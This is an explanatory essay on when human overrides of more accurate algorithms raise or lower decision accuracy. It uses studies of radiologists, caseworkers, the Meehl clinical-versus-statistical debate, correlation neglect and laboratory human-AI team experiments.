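# Human override of stronger algorithms: team accuracy, individual rights and the quality of public services

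## What a human override is and how its effect is measured

A human override is a final decision that a person makes against an algorithm's output. Public agencies, hospitals and courts use algorithms to recommend what to do about an individual, but in most of these settings a person may decide otherwise. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) uses data from 2022 to study one such setting, the Swedish Public Employment Service. When someone registers as unemployed, an algorithm uses 26 facts about the person and their neighbourhood to predict whether they will find work unaided within six months. It then recommends either independent job search or a programme such as coaching or vocational training. A caseworker normally meets the jobseeker remotely within two weeks, asks a set of standard questions and makes the decision. A caseworker who believes the jobseeker will find work quickly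 can reject a recommendation of coaching and choose independent search, but must record a reason.

Whether the power to override an algorithm makes decisions better or worse is an empirical question. The answer may not settle whether that power deserves protection, because a person may have a claim to human judgment that does not depend on its being more accurate. Laws in several countries already protect human intervention, usually where a decision would otherwise be solely automated (made with no meaningful human involvement).

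### Measuring the effect

Researchers measure the effect of overrides by comparing three arrangements. Under *machine alone*, the algorithm's output is used unchanged. Under *human alone*, the person decides without the algorithm. Under *team*, the person can see the algorithm's output when deciding.

A study of knee scans shows how the three can differ. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed data from 12 radiologists in Italy who classified knee lesions. Each radiologist first gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the output of a simulated AI system, then gave a final diagnosis. The published counts cover 1,548 diagnoses, grouped as follows.

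| | Radiologist accepted the output | Radiologist overrode the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 993 | 249 | 1,242 |
| Machine wrong | 103 | 203 | 306 |

The machine alone was right 1,242 times, or 80%, and the radiologists alone were right 76% of the time. The team was right 77% of the time, counting the 993 cases where a radiologist accepted a right output and the 203 where a radiologist corrected a wrong one. So the machine helped the radiologists a little, but the hospital would have had more right diagnoses by using the machine alone.

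The 203 are *corrective overrides*, which replace a wrong machine output with a right decision, and the 249 are *harmful overrides*, which do the reverse. *Override precision* is the share of all overrides that are corrective, in this case 203 out of 452, or 45%. When there are two possible answers and both kinds of error count the same, overrides help on average only if that share is above one half. The radiologists corrected two thirds of the machine's errors but also rejected a fifth of its right answers. Because right answers were four times as common as errors, the overrides introduced more wrong diagnoses than they corrected.

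In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use *synergy* to mean that a team does better than both the human alone and the machine alone, and human *augmentation* to mean that it does better than the human alone, whether or not it beats the machine. The knee study found augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that augmentation is a sensible thing to measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the human alone is then the only alternative to the team. Where the machine could decide by itself, the comparison with the machine matters too. If the team is less accurate, the gap is one measure of how much accuracy is lost by requiring a human decision.

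With the same experimental design, a team of human and machine can do better than the machine on one task and worse on another. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used one interface and one pool of participants for several tasks, with a machine that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%, so the team did worse than the machine. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%, which counts as synergy because the team beat both the people and the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves.

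Synergy is still possible when the machine is stronger than the person. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns reviewers who check the legal requirements for default judgments, which are court rulings against a party who has not responded. The AI assistant beat unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who worked with it generally did better than either, and caught most of its mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of question answering, people alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right, the best AI on the team got about three quarters, and teams got 81.7%. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so most of the human contribution must have come from choosing well between the AIs, which is a different skill from overruling one.

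All of these studies can check decisions against known correct answers, which agencies often lack. In Sweden, nobody can observe whether a jobseeker whom the caseworker sent on a programme would have found work without it, so simply comparing the caseworkers' record with the algorithm's would mislead. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Because the booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, Rambjer could estimate the missing outcomes by comparing caseworkers who sent different shares of similar people on programmes. The reliability of field evidence on overrides generally depends on how well a method of this kind works.

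### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers compared expert judgement with simple formulas long before modern AI. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees from Illinois prisons, counting how many of 21 favourable factors applied to each. Prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail (Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

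In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, asked more generally whether it is better to combine the same facts about a person by expert judgment or by a formula. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one counted, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinician or better, though the clinicians often had more information. Four decades later Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies: 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formula's average advantage at about 10%.

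Most of this evidence compares humans alone with machines alone. One study in Meehl's book came closer to an override experiment. Melton had 14 counselors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students after an interview of about an hour. According to Meehl's summary, as extracted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, counselors who knew the formula's forecast still tended to do worse than the formula, a result of borderline statistical significance. Poor forecasters who were free to use the formula's table did as well as the good ones. This is another example of augmentation without synergy.

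Meehl also gave the best-known reason for keeping a human. In his example, a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but we then learn that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. It would be foolish to keep relying on the formula. A *broken-leg case* is one in which the person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. Each such fact is too rare for whoever built the formula to have included it, but there are many different ones, and Grove and Meehl accept that together they may cover a sizable group of people.

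Grove and Meehl deny that cases like the hip cast justify overrides in general. Where clinician and formula agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and the studies show that they do not. Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be wrong. They add that clinicians fail to notice this because people remember the case in which they could have corrected the formula and forget the mistakes they would have introduced elsewhere. Most of what a parole board or a therapist knows is also unlike a hip cast, which anyone can verify and which everyone agrees would keep a person from going out for the evening.

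The arithmetic is sound, but the argument proves slightly less than it seems to, because not every disagreement with the formula is an override. In the 64 studies that ended level, departures from the formula must have been right about as often as wrong. Grove and Meehl observe that many disagreements probably involve no special fact, only a clinician weighing the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Genuine broken-leg overrides might improve accuracy while these other departures cancel out the gain. If so, the right advice would be to override rarely and only on clear grounds, and telling clinicians to give up their broken-leg overrides could make their predictions less accurate. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested this.

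### Two opposite failures

A reviewer can fail by accepting too many of a machine's outputs or by rejecting too many. *Automation bias* is accepting an output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an output because it comes from a machine, even when the machine is more reliable. Early research on decision aids focused mostly on automation bias, with some justification. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions in flight simulations, and that faulty prompts caused radiologists to miss cancers. As machines improve, they produce fewer wrong outputs to accept and more right ones to reject, so the balance of risk shifts toward algorithm aversion.

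In the knee study, the radiologist's first answer was right and the machine was wrong in 223 cases, and the radiologists gave up their right answer in only 21 of them. In another 284 cases, the machine was right and the radiologist's first answer was wrong, and the radiologists kept their wrong answer in 238 of them.

The term "algorithm aversion" implies a motive that may not apply to all 238 cases. A radiologist may hold on to a first impression against any adviser, human or not, and Campagner and colleagues classify these cases as a bias toward one's own earlier judgment. In-Mind suggests other motives. People who are legally and ethically responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and feel that merely approving the machine's answer would be a dereliction of duty. They also underestimate the machine's accuracy, even when shown the statistics. Better information about the machine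 might correct that underestimate but would do little for someone who feels obliged to contribute.

### Which human power is at stake

The Swedish caseworker has a *standing override power*, which is the authority to replace the algorithm's output in any case without a request from the person affected. This power had limits in the period Rambjer studied. A caseworker needed a committee's approval to move someone into job search assistance against the algorithm's recommendation, and the agency strongly discouraged overrides in the other direction.

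*Review on request* is a human re-examination that happens only when the person affected asks for it. People seldom contest mistakes in their own favour, so most of those errors will remain, but reviewers also won't see the many correct outputs that nobody disputes and that a reviewer with a standing power might wrongly change. Swedish jobseekers must have a chance to object to a placement, but this is not strictly review on request, because the caseworker who hears the objection was going to decide the case anyway.

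In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. The losses in those experiments therefore occurred under something like a standing override power. They are weak evidence about a system in which the machine's output stands unless someone complains.

Human control over whether an agency uses a system is different from overriding its individual outputs. The Swedish algorithm classified 68% of outcomes correctly, against 57% for random classification, and in April 2023 the agency updated it because it performed poorly. People made that decision about the system as a whole, without deciding any individual case. An agency could keep full control of this kind and never override an output, so an argument for human control of AI in general does not by itself support individual overrides.

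### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy score treats all errors as equal, which can mislead, as the Illinois parole figures show. The two psychiatrists were right 85% and 80% of the time when they predicted success, against 76% for the formula, but only 30% and 51% of the time when they predicted failure, against 69% for the formula. The psychiatrists also skipped an unknown number of doubtful cases, which inflates their accuracy figures. A board that cared only about the people it released might have preferred the psychiatrists, but a prisoner whom a psychiatrist had wrongly marked as a likely failure would have wanted the formula.

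Whether a human-AI team outperforms the AI alone can depend on what is counted. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), scorers used an AI system to mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings. The teams typically did no better than the AI alone when judged event by event. But when scorers used the AI as a final quality check, the teams frequently beat it on the total counts that matter to a clinician.

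Caseworkers may also override an algorithm to pursue goals that it was not designed to serve. The Swedish government wants programmes to go to those at highest risk of long unemployment, and it also wants to raise overall employment, but the algorithm predicts only the risk. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work alone and a 25% chance with a programme, while another has a 50% chance alone and a 65% chance with it. A perfect predictor of risk would recommend the programme for the first, although the second would gain three times as much from it. A caseworker who sends the second jobseeker instead increases expected employment, but the choice counts as an error when measured against the algorithm's goal. Rambjer's framework allows for such overrides, but that does not mean real caseworkers can identify these jobseekers.

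Other effects have to be measured separately, because counting right and wrong predictions does not reveal them. Grimon and Mills randomised child protection workers' access to an algorithm, and Stockholm University's *New Working Paper* reports fewer hospitalisations linked to maltreatment and less surveillance of Black children. Fairness between groups can also change independently of accuracy. Rambjer found that the Swedish algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects as a group warranted. Caseworkers narrowed that gap, while employment among natives fell.

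Fair treatment also depends on how an official reaches a decision. If a caseworker listens to a jobseeker's objection, weighs it and then follows the algorithm, the jobseeker enters the same programme as if nobody had listened, and the accuracy score is the same.

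## The arithmetic of override when the machine is stronger

For a decision with two possible answers, three rates determine whether overrides raise or lower accuracy. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *s* the chance that a reviewer overrides an output that is wrong, and *f* the chance that the reviewer overrides an output that is right. With only two answers, overriding a wrong output always gives a right decision and overriding a right output always gives a wrong one. Compared with the machine alone, corrective overrides add *e·s* to accuracy and harmful overrides subtract (1 − *e*)·*f*:

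change in accuracy = *e·s* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

Overrides help only if *s/f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*. For example, if the machine is right 80% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Equivalently, override precision has to be above one half.

Suppose a reviewer overrides 60% of the machine's wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. The effect over 1,000 decisions depends on the machine's error rate as follows.

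| Machine's error rate | Errors corrected | Right outputs overturned | Override precision | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60% | +4.0 points |
| 14.3% (1 in 7) | 86 of 143 | 86 of 857 | 50% | none |
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 24% | −6.5 points |
| 1% | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 6% | −9.3 points |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a better machine leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly reject. Likewise, even a good test for a rare disease gives more false alarms than true detections, because so few of the people screened are ill. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors breaks even by wrongly rejecting about 3% of correct outputs if the machine errs 5% of the time, but only 0.6% if it errs 1% of the time. The possible gain also shrinks. With the 1% machine, a perfect reviewer would add one percentage point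 of accuracy, while the reviewer in the table lowers it by more than nine.

In practice *s* and *f* may change as the machine improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) concerns people who check matches proposed by commercial face recognition algorithms. Stricter security settings left fewer false matches, but reviewers found the remaining ones harder to spot. At the strictest setting, untrained reviewers still detected about 80% of them. That is a high *s*, but their sensitivity, which measures how well they told true matches from false ones, was only about 1 on a scale where 0 is guessing. These two figures imply that the reviewers would also reject roughly 44% of true matches. At those rates, they would improve plain accuracy only if more than a third of the proposed matches were false. However, a false match can lead the police to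 the wrong person, so plain accuracy may be a poor measure here.

### Unequal costs and more than two answers

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the required override precision depends on the direction of the override. Suppose that missing a tumour is four times as bad as a false alarm. If a radiologist changes the machine's "no tumour" to "tumour", a corrective override prevents four units of harm and a harmful one adds one unit, so these overrides reduce total harm if more than one in five is corrective. Overrides from "tumour" to "no tumour" reduce total harm only if more than four in five are corrective. In general, the required precision is the harm from the error that the override might introduce, divided by the sum of the harms from the two kinds of error.

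Overrides that lower accuracy can still be justified if they prevent the more harmful kind of error. In the table, 24% of overrides of the 5% machine were corrective. If every override changed "no tumour" to "tumour", these would do more good than harm as long as a missed tumour was more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. For the 1% machine, it would have to be more than 16 times as bad.

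The weight given to each type of error can also reverse the ranking of human and machine. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared judges deciding alone with a pretrial risk score used alone. The score produced more false positives, meaning defendants wrongly treated as risky. When the outcome was failure to appear in court, the judges did better if a false positive counted at least 1.63 times as much as a false negative. For new violent crime the threshold was only 0.35, so a missed offence could count more than twice as much as a needless restriction and the judges would still do better.

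When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can correctly reject the machine's answer and still pick another wrong one. If *c* is the chance that the replacement for a wrong output is right, the gain from overrides falls from *e·s* to *e·s·c*. In the first row of the table, the four-point gain disappears if a third of these replacements are wrong. The break-even precision also changes. Corrective overrides must still outnumber harmful ones, but they can make up less than half of all overrides, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't affect accuracy.

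*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) applies this accounting to AI methods that override other AI answers. Three language models answered 150 competition mathematics questions, and the most common of 16 responses became the default answer. The default was replaced only if a set number of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. When the default was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time, so choosing better among them could not have fixed most of the errors.

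Requiring more attempts to agree before an override helped in one setting and hurt in another. When the further attempts came from running computer programs, requiring six to agree instead of five cut harmful overrides from 0.67 per 100 cases to none, while corrective overrides fell only from 2.81 to 2.59. When they came from a more accurate model, requiring all eight to agree instead of five cut corrective overrides from 9.04 per 100 to 0.52. Ma and Zhang also found that letting a stronger model correct the weakest one gave worse results than using the stronger model alone, so keeping the weaker party's answer as the default can make results worse even if the stronger party can override it.

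### Human Correction and the dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues prove that a condition they call *Human Correction* is necessary and sufficient for synergy, provided that the machine is more accurate than the human and the team never changes an answer on which the two agree. Human Correction holds if the machine is wrong more often than right in the cases where the final decision sides with the human's first judgment over the machine's.

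If the team keeps every answer on which the human and the machine agree, its answer differs from the machine's only when the human overrides the machine. The team is therefore more accurate than the machine exactly when most of those overrides correct an error. Since the machine is more accurate than the human, such a team is more accurate than either alone.

The knee scans show how a team can miss this condition. The machine was wrong 19.8% of the time (*e*), and the team overrode 66.3% of its wrong outputs (*s*) and 20% of its right ones (*f*). The team was therefore 3.3 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, but it needed a factor of more than 4.1. The formula gives 0.198 × 0.663 − 0.802 × 0.200, or about −0.03, which is the drop from the machine's 80% accuracy to the team's 77%.

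Human Correction counts only the overrides that followed the radiologist's first diagnosis. Of these, 202 were corrective and 238 harmful, so 46% were corrective. In the other 12 overrides, the radiologist had first agreed with the machine and then changed the answer, once for the better and 11 times for the worse. The team got 46 fewer diagnoses right than the machine did. Overrides that followed the radiologist's first diagnosis account for 36 of these, and changes to agreed answers account for the other ten.

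In 95% of the cases, either the radiologist's first diagnosis or the machine's output was right, so the team had the information to do far better. Avoiding 47 of the 249 harmful overrides would have been enough for the team to beat the machine.

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical datasets, including the knee scans, using the same three-step procedure. The last three columns below are calculated from the published counts.

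| Task | Human alone | Machine alone | Team | Machine errors corrected (*s*) | Right outputs overturned (*f*) | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% | 37% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% | 45% |
| Small bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% | 48% |
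| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% | 69% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% | 60% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% | 74% |

The ulcerative colitis data are close to the first row of the worked example. The machine was wrong 20% of the time, the clinicians overrode 63% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones, and the team was about four percentage points more accurate than the machine.

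Synergy appeared in all three datasets where the clinicians were more accurate than the machine, if only slightly, and in none of the four where the machine was stronger. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine hinders synergy by making people less willing or less able to correct it.

The pattern is real, but the counts do not support erosion as the explanation. The radiologists corrected 66% of a stronger machine's errors and failed to achieve synergy, while the endoscopists who assessed colorectal lesions corrected 42% of a weaker machine's errors and achieved it. In all four failures, many more clinicians kept a wrong first answer against a right output than gave up a right answer for a wrong output (649 against 75 for bleeding risk). The trap can also arise without any change in behaviour, because a stronger machine raises the ratio of *s* to *f*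 that the same clinicians must reach.

Campagner and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow users down, for example by asking for their judgment before showing the machine's advice. All seven datasets were already collected that way. Asking first may well protect people from automation bias, but the four failures came mostly from people relying on the machine too little.

Overrides were better in the colorectal data. When the endoscopists disagreed with the machine and kept their first answer, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. They overturned only one in 18 of the machine's right outputs, compared with one in five on the knee scans. Because the endoscopists were stronger than the machine, synergy also required them to gain from it. They gained overall, switching to the machine's answer 827 times when their first answer was wrong and 540 times when it was right.

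The result depended on both the reviewers and the machine. If the endoscopists' rates had applied to the knee machine, the team would have beaten it by almost four points. If the radiologists' rates had applied to the colorectal machine, which erred 27% of the time, that team would have gained about three points. These swaps are only a thought experiment, because *s* and *f* depend on the task as well as the people. Five of the seven datasets used simulated machines, so the machines' accuracy reflects the researchers' design rather than the performance of a product in use. The two datasets with real systems, spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions, both showed synergy.

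### Evidence counted twice

Reviewers can go wrong because they and the machine often rely on the same evidence. Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease. A blood test then favours the disease by four to one, and the physician's examination points against it by five to one. If the two findings are independent, the combined odds are four to five, and the physician should conclude that the disease is probably absent. A machine that uses only the blood test reports odds of four to one in favour. This adds no evidence, but a physician who treats it as a separate opinion multiplies the odds by four again, making them 16 to 5 in favour, and accepts an output they should have overridden.

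Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. It can also lead people to treat agreement as confirmation. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, gives the example of a radiologist who thinks a wrong diagnosis has been verified because the AI agrees with it.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse the effect in a model where a person and a machine each estimate a quantity from a common pool of clues. The *overlap* is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. The strength of each party's evidence is its precision, the inverse of the variance of its error. A person who combines the two estimates correctly discounts the shared part, so access to the machine can never make that person worse. A person who neglects the overlap weights both estimates as if they were independent.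 The expected squared error is then

1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*²

where *λ* is the overlap, *a* is the machine's precision, and *T* is the total precision of prior knowledge, person and machine. The first term is the error that the person would make if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap.

For example, let prior knowledge and the person's clues each have precision 1, let the machine's clues have precision 1.2, and let the overlap be two thirds. The expected squared errors are:

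| Arrangement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.500 |
| Machine alone | 0.455 |
| Team that neglects the overlap | 0.469 |
| Team that combines the estimates correctly | 0.438 |

The machine lacks a fifth of the person's evidence, so combining their judgments correctly would make the team more accurate than either alone. If the person double-counts the evidence that both have, the team is still more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the machine alone.

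At this level of overlap, the person alone does best when the machine's precision is below 0.67, the team does best between 0.67 and 1.11, and the machine alone does best above 1.11. If the overlap exceeds three quarters, the team is never best.

Amin and colleagues argue that progress in AI alone will not remove the overlap between what the person and the machine know. If a machine improves by drawing more clues from the same pool, it picks up new and redundant ones in roughly constant proportions. As the machine learns more of what the person knows, the person's own estimate should get less weight. Someone who ignores the overlap keeps giving that estimate full weight, so eventually the machine alone is more accurate than the two together.

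This outcome depends on people failing to improve their use of the machine, because a person who combined the estimates correctly would never do worse than the machine alone. But people may learn to use it better. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a reanalysis suggesting that earlier verdicts on such teams were too pessimistic.

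Double-counting may not be the main problem in practice either. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and applied it to data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer, saw one from either GPT-4o (a 2024 model) or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and then answered again. The workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82% overall, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, against 85.1% for the workers it assisted. Llama's accuracy alone did not differ significantly from that of the workers it assisted.

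The estimated overlap was small, 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and Kong and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that workers completely ignored the overlap. Undertrust was the larger problem, as workers gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They also treated the two systems much the same, so most of the difference in results came from the systems' ability. This lends some support to holding *s* and *f* steady in the worked example, at least for people who have had little time to learn.

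When a worker's first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the worker switched to GPT-4o's answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that weighed the worker's stated confidence against GPT-4o's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. The workers could read the system's answer and judge its reasoning, which apparently helped more with the weaker system than better-calibrated trust did.

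Undertrust has a small advantage in the model, because a person who discounts the machine also discounts the evidence they would otherwise count twice. But it also means the machine can be less strong and still do better alone. With an overlap of one half, the machine alone does better than a person who gives its evidence full weight once that evidence is 1.62 times as strong as the person's own. If the person gives it half weight, the threshold falls to 1.41 times.

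*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports similar stubbornness across ten datasets. People rejected 80% of the wrong AI advice that opposed their first choice, but they also seldom changed their minds when the opposing advice was right. This is one reason to combine independent judgments from the person and the AI instead of showing one the other's answer.

### No rule for disagreements is safe everywhere

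A fixed rule for when to follow the person and when to follow the machine, such as following whichever is more confident, cannot safely prevent these mistakes in every task. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies rules that turn two probabilities, one from the person and one from the machine, into a yes or a no. It assumes that both parties are *calibrated*, meaning that in the cases where either says 80%, the answer is yes 80% of the time. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the weaker party, whatever the task. They prove that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party, except possibly when the other party is certain.

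The following example uses the method of their proof. There are 21 cases of three kinds.

| Number of cases | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | yes | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | no | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 20% |

The person and the machine are both calibrated. The person gives yes a probability of 80% in 20 cases, and the answer is yes in 16 of them. The machine gives yes a probability of 20% in five cases, and the answer is yes in one of them. The machine alone gets 20 cases right, and the person alone gets 17.

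If the person now overrides the machine whenever they are at least 80% sure, the team gets 17 cases right, because the person is wrong in all four cases where their estimate is 80% and the machine's is 20%. Someone who is right 80% of the time in general is not necessarily right 80% of the time when the machine disagrees. Peng and colleagues mix examples like this one with others in which following the machine is the mistake, and so construct tasks where the team does worse than either the person or the machine alone.

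If the person overrides only when certain, the team gets all 21 cases right. Peng and colleagues find only this form of collaboration safe, where one party makes the decisions and the other corrects only obvious mistakes. Meehl's professor with the hip cast is an example. The standard is strict, because a calibrated person who claims certainty is never wrong, so 95% confidence is not enough.

The theorem shows only that no rule of this kind comes with a guarantee. A particular rule may still work well on a particular task, so Campagner and colleagues go too far in reading the theorem as showing that synergy is generally impossible for such rules. The theorem also covers only two-answer decisions and plain accuracy. If squared error is the measure, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the weaker party.

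Peng and colleagues also suggest a solution, which is to learn from data how the human's and the machine's predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. To do this, an agency has to record which was right when the reviewer and the machine disagreed. It needs the same record to calculate override precision.

### What has to be true for the formula to work

An agency that relies on the formula has to know the machine's error rate, which is hard to establish for a very accurate machine. If an auditor checks 100 outputs and finds no errors, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. The agency therefore can't tell from the audit whether, without lowering overall accuracy, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors could reject nearly 2% of right outputs or almost none.

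Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who does not know how closely the machine's predictions track the truth. Knowing this would let the person benefit from any new information in the predictions. Even without knowing it, the person can be sure of some benefit if the machine meets a minimum level of accuracy and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If they do, a guaranteed benefit requires a more accurate machine or a less accurate person, which Byun and Wilder describe as a move towards automation. In forecasting and social science benchmarks, they found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated. Prompting the models to look for what others had missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

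The error rate also has to be stable. Suppose a machine normally errs 1% of the time, but 30% of the time after a change in its input data. The reviewer from the worked example would lower accuracy by 9.3 points in normal periods and raise it by 11 in bad ones. Overrides would improve accuracy on average only if the bad periods took up nearly half the time. Keeping reviewers in case the machine breaks down makes more sense if they notice the breakdown and override more often.

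Clustered errors do not change the expected effect of overrides for given rates, but they make those rates harder to estimate from past results, because a single fault may account for most of the errors on record. The same images and clinicians recur in the small bowel data, so 339 corrective overrides against 360 harmful ones are not firm evidence that the team was worse than the machine. But clustering can help a reviewer, who may find one error and then correct every other case with the same cause. Errors that affect many cases at once can also do harm that a count of wrong decisions does not capture.

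None of the rates can be measured until people agree on what counts as a right decision. Even then, the reference answers may contain mistakes. If 5% of them are wrong, independently of the machine's errors, a machine that errs 1% of the time will seem to err about 6% of the time. A reviewer who shares the habits of the experts behind those answers will then get credit for overriding decisions the machine got right. Where people disagree about the goal, as they might over the Swedish programme places, better data will not help, because the same override can be corrective by one standard and harmful by another.

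## Laboratory experiments that compare people, machines and teams

The largest body of evidence on teams comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who looked for experiments that measured the human alone, the machine alone and the team on the same task. Their search covered January 2020 to June 2023 and returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These papers contain 106 experiments, which produced 370 results because many of them tried several versions of a system or scored it in several ways.

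### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from very different tasks by converting each one to *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.5 means that the team was five points less accurate than whatever it was compared with. With a standard deviation of four points, the same *g* would mean a loss of two points. So *g* measures the direction and relative size of an effect, but not the number of wrong decisions.

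| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the better of human and machine, all results | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the machine, where the machine was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Team against the human, where the human was stronger | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Team against the human, all results | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Team against the human, where the machine was stronger | +0.74 | +0.63 to +0.85 |

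Where the machine was stronger, the team scored 0.74 higher than the human and 0.54 lower than the machine. The typical team therefore closed a little more than half the gap between the human's score and the machine's. People used the machine's advice a good deal, but they would have done better to follow it every time. In the task with fake hotel reviews, for example, they gained 14 of the 18 points that separated them from the machine.

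The average is a poor guide to any single system. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The type of task explains some of these differences. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as officials usually do, teams did 0.27 worse than the better of the person and the machine alone. When participants created something, such as a text or an image, teams did 0.19 better, though that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

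Publication bias probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of it when they compared teams with the better of the human and the machine, and journals would probably favour studies in which teams succeed. They did find signs of it when they compared teams with the human alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

The machines in these experiments are old. The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so few of the experiments can have used a large language model, and none used anything like the systems of late 2026. As machines improve, they outperform people at more tasks. The average over all 370 results may therefore be too favourable to teams that use current machines, and the −0.54 for tasks where the machine was stronger is the more relevant figure.

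### A lie detector that was usually right

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 373 people online each judged ten short statements about events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Half the statements contained lies. Next to each statement, participants saw the verdict of a fictitious AI system. The researchers had set the system to be right 89% of the time for some participants, which made it far more accurate than they were, and 54% of the time for others. Participants then gave their own verdict on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth".

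Loconte and colleagues scored these verdicts by how well they separated truths from lies. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5. The accurate system alone scored 0.90, but participants who used it scored 0.76. With the inaccurate system, participants scored 0.57 and the system 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. These scores measure ranking, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.76 does not mean that 14 in every 100 verdicts changed from right to wrong.

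The researchers excluded anyone who failed to recall the system's accuracy afterwards, so ignorance of its record can't explain the loss. Overconfidence may explain part of it. Participants who rated their own ability more highly compared with the system's tended to depart further from its verdicts. Nobody in the experiment judged the statements unaided, so it cannot show directly whether the system helped. It probably did, since earlier research found that people detect lies unaided about as well as they would by guessing.

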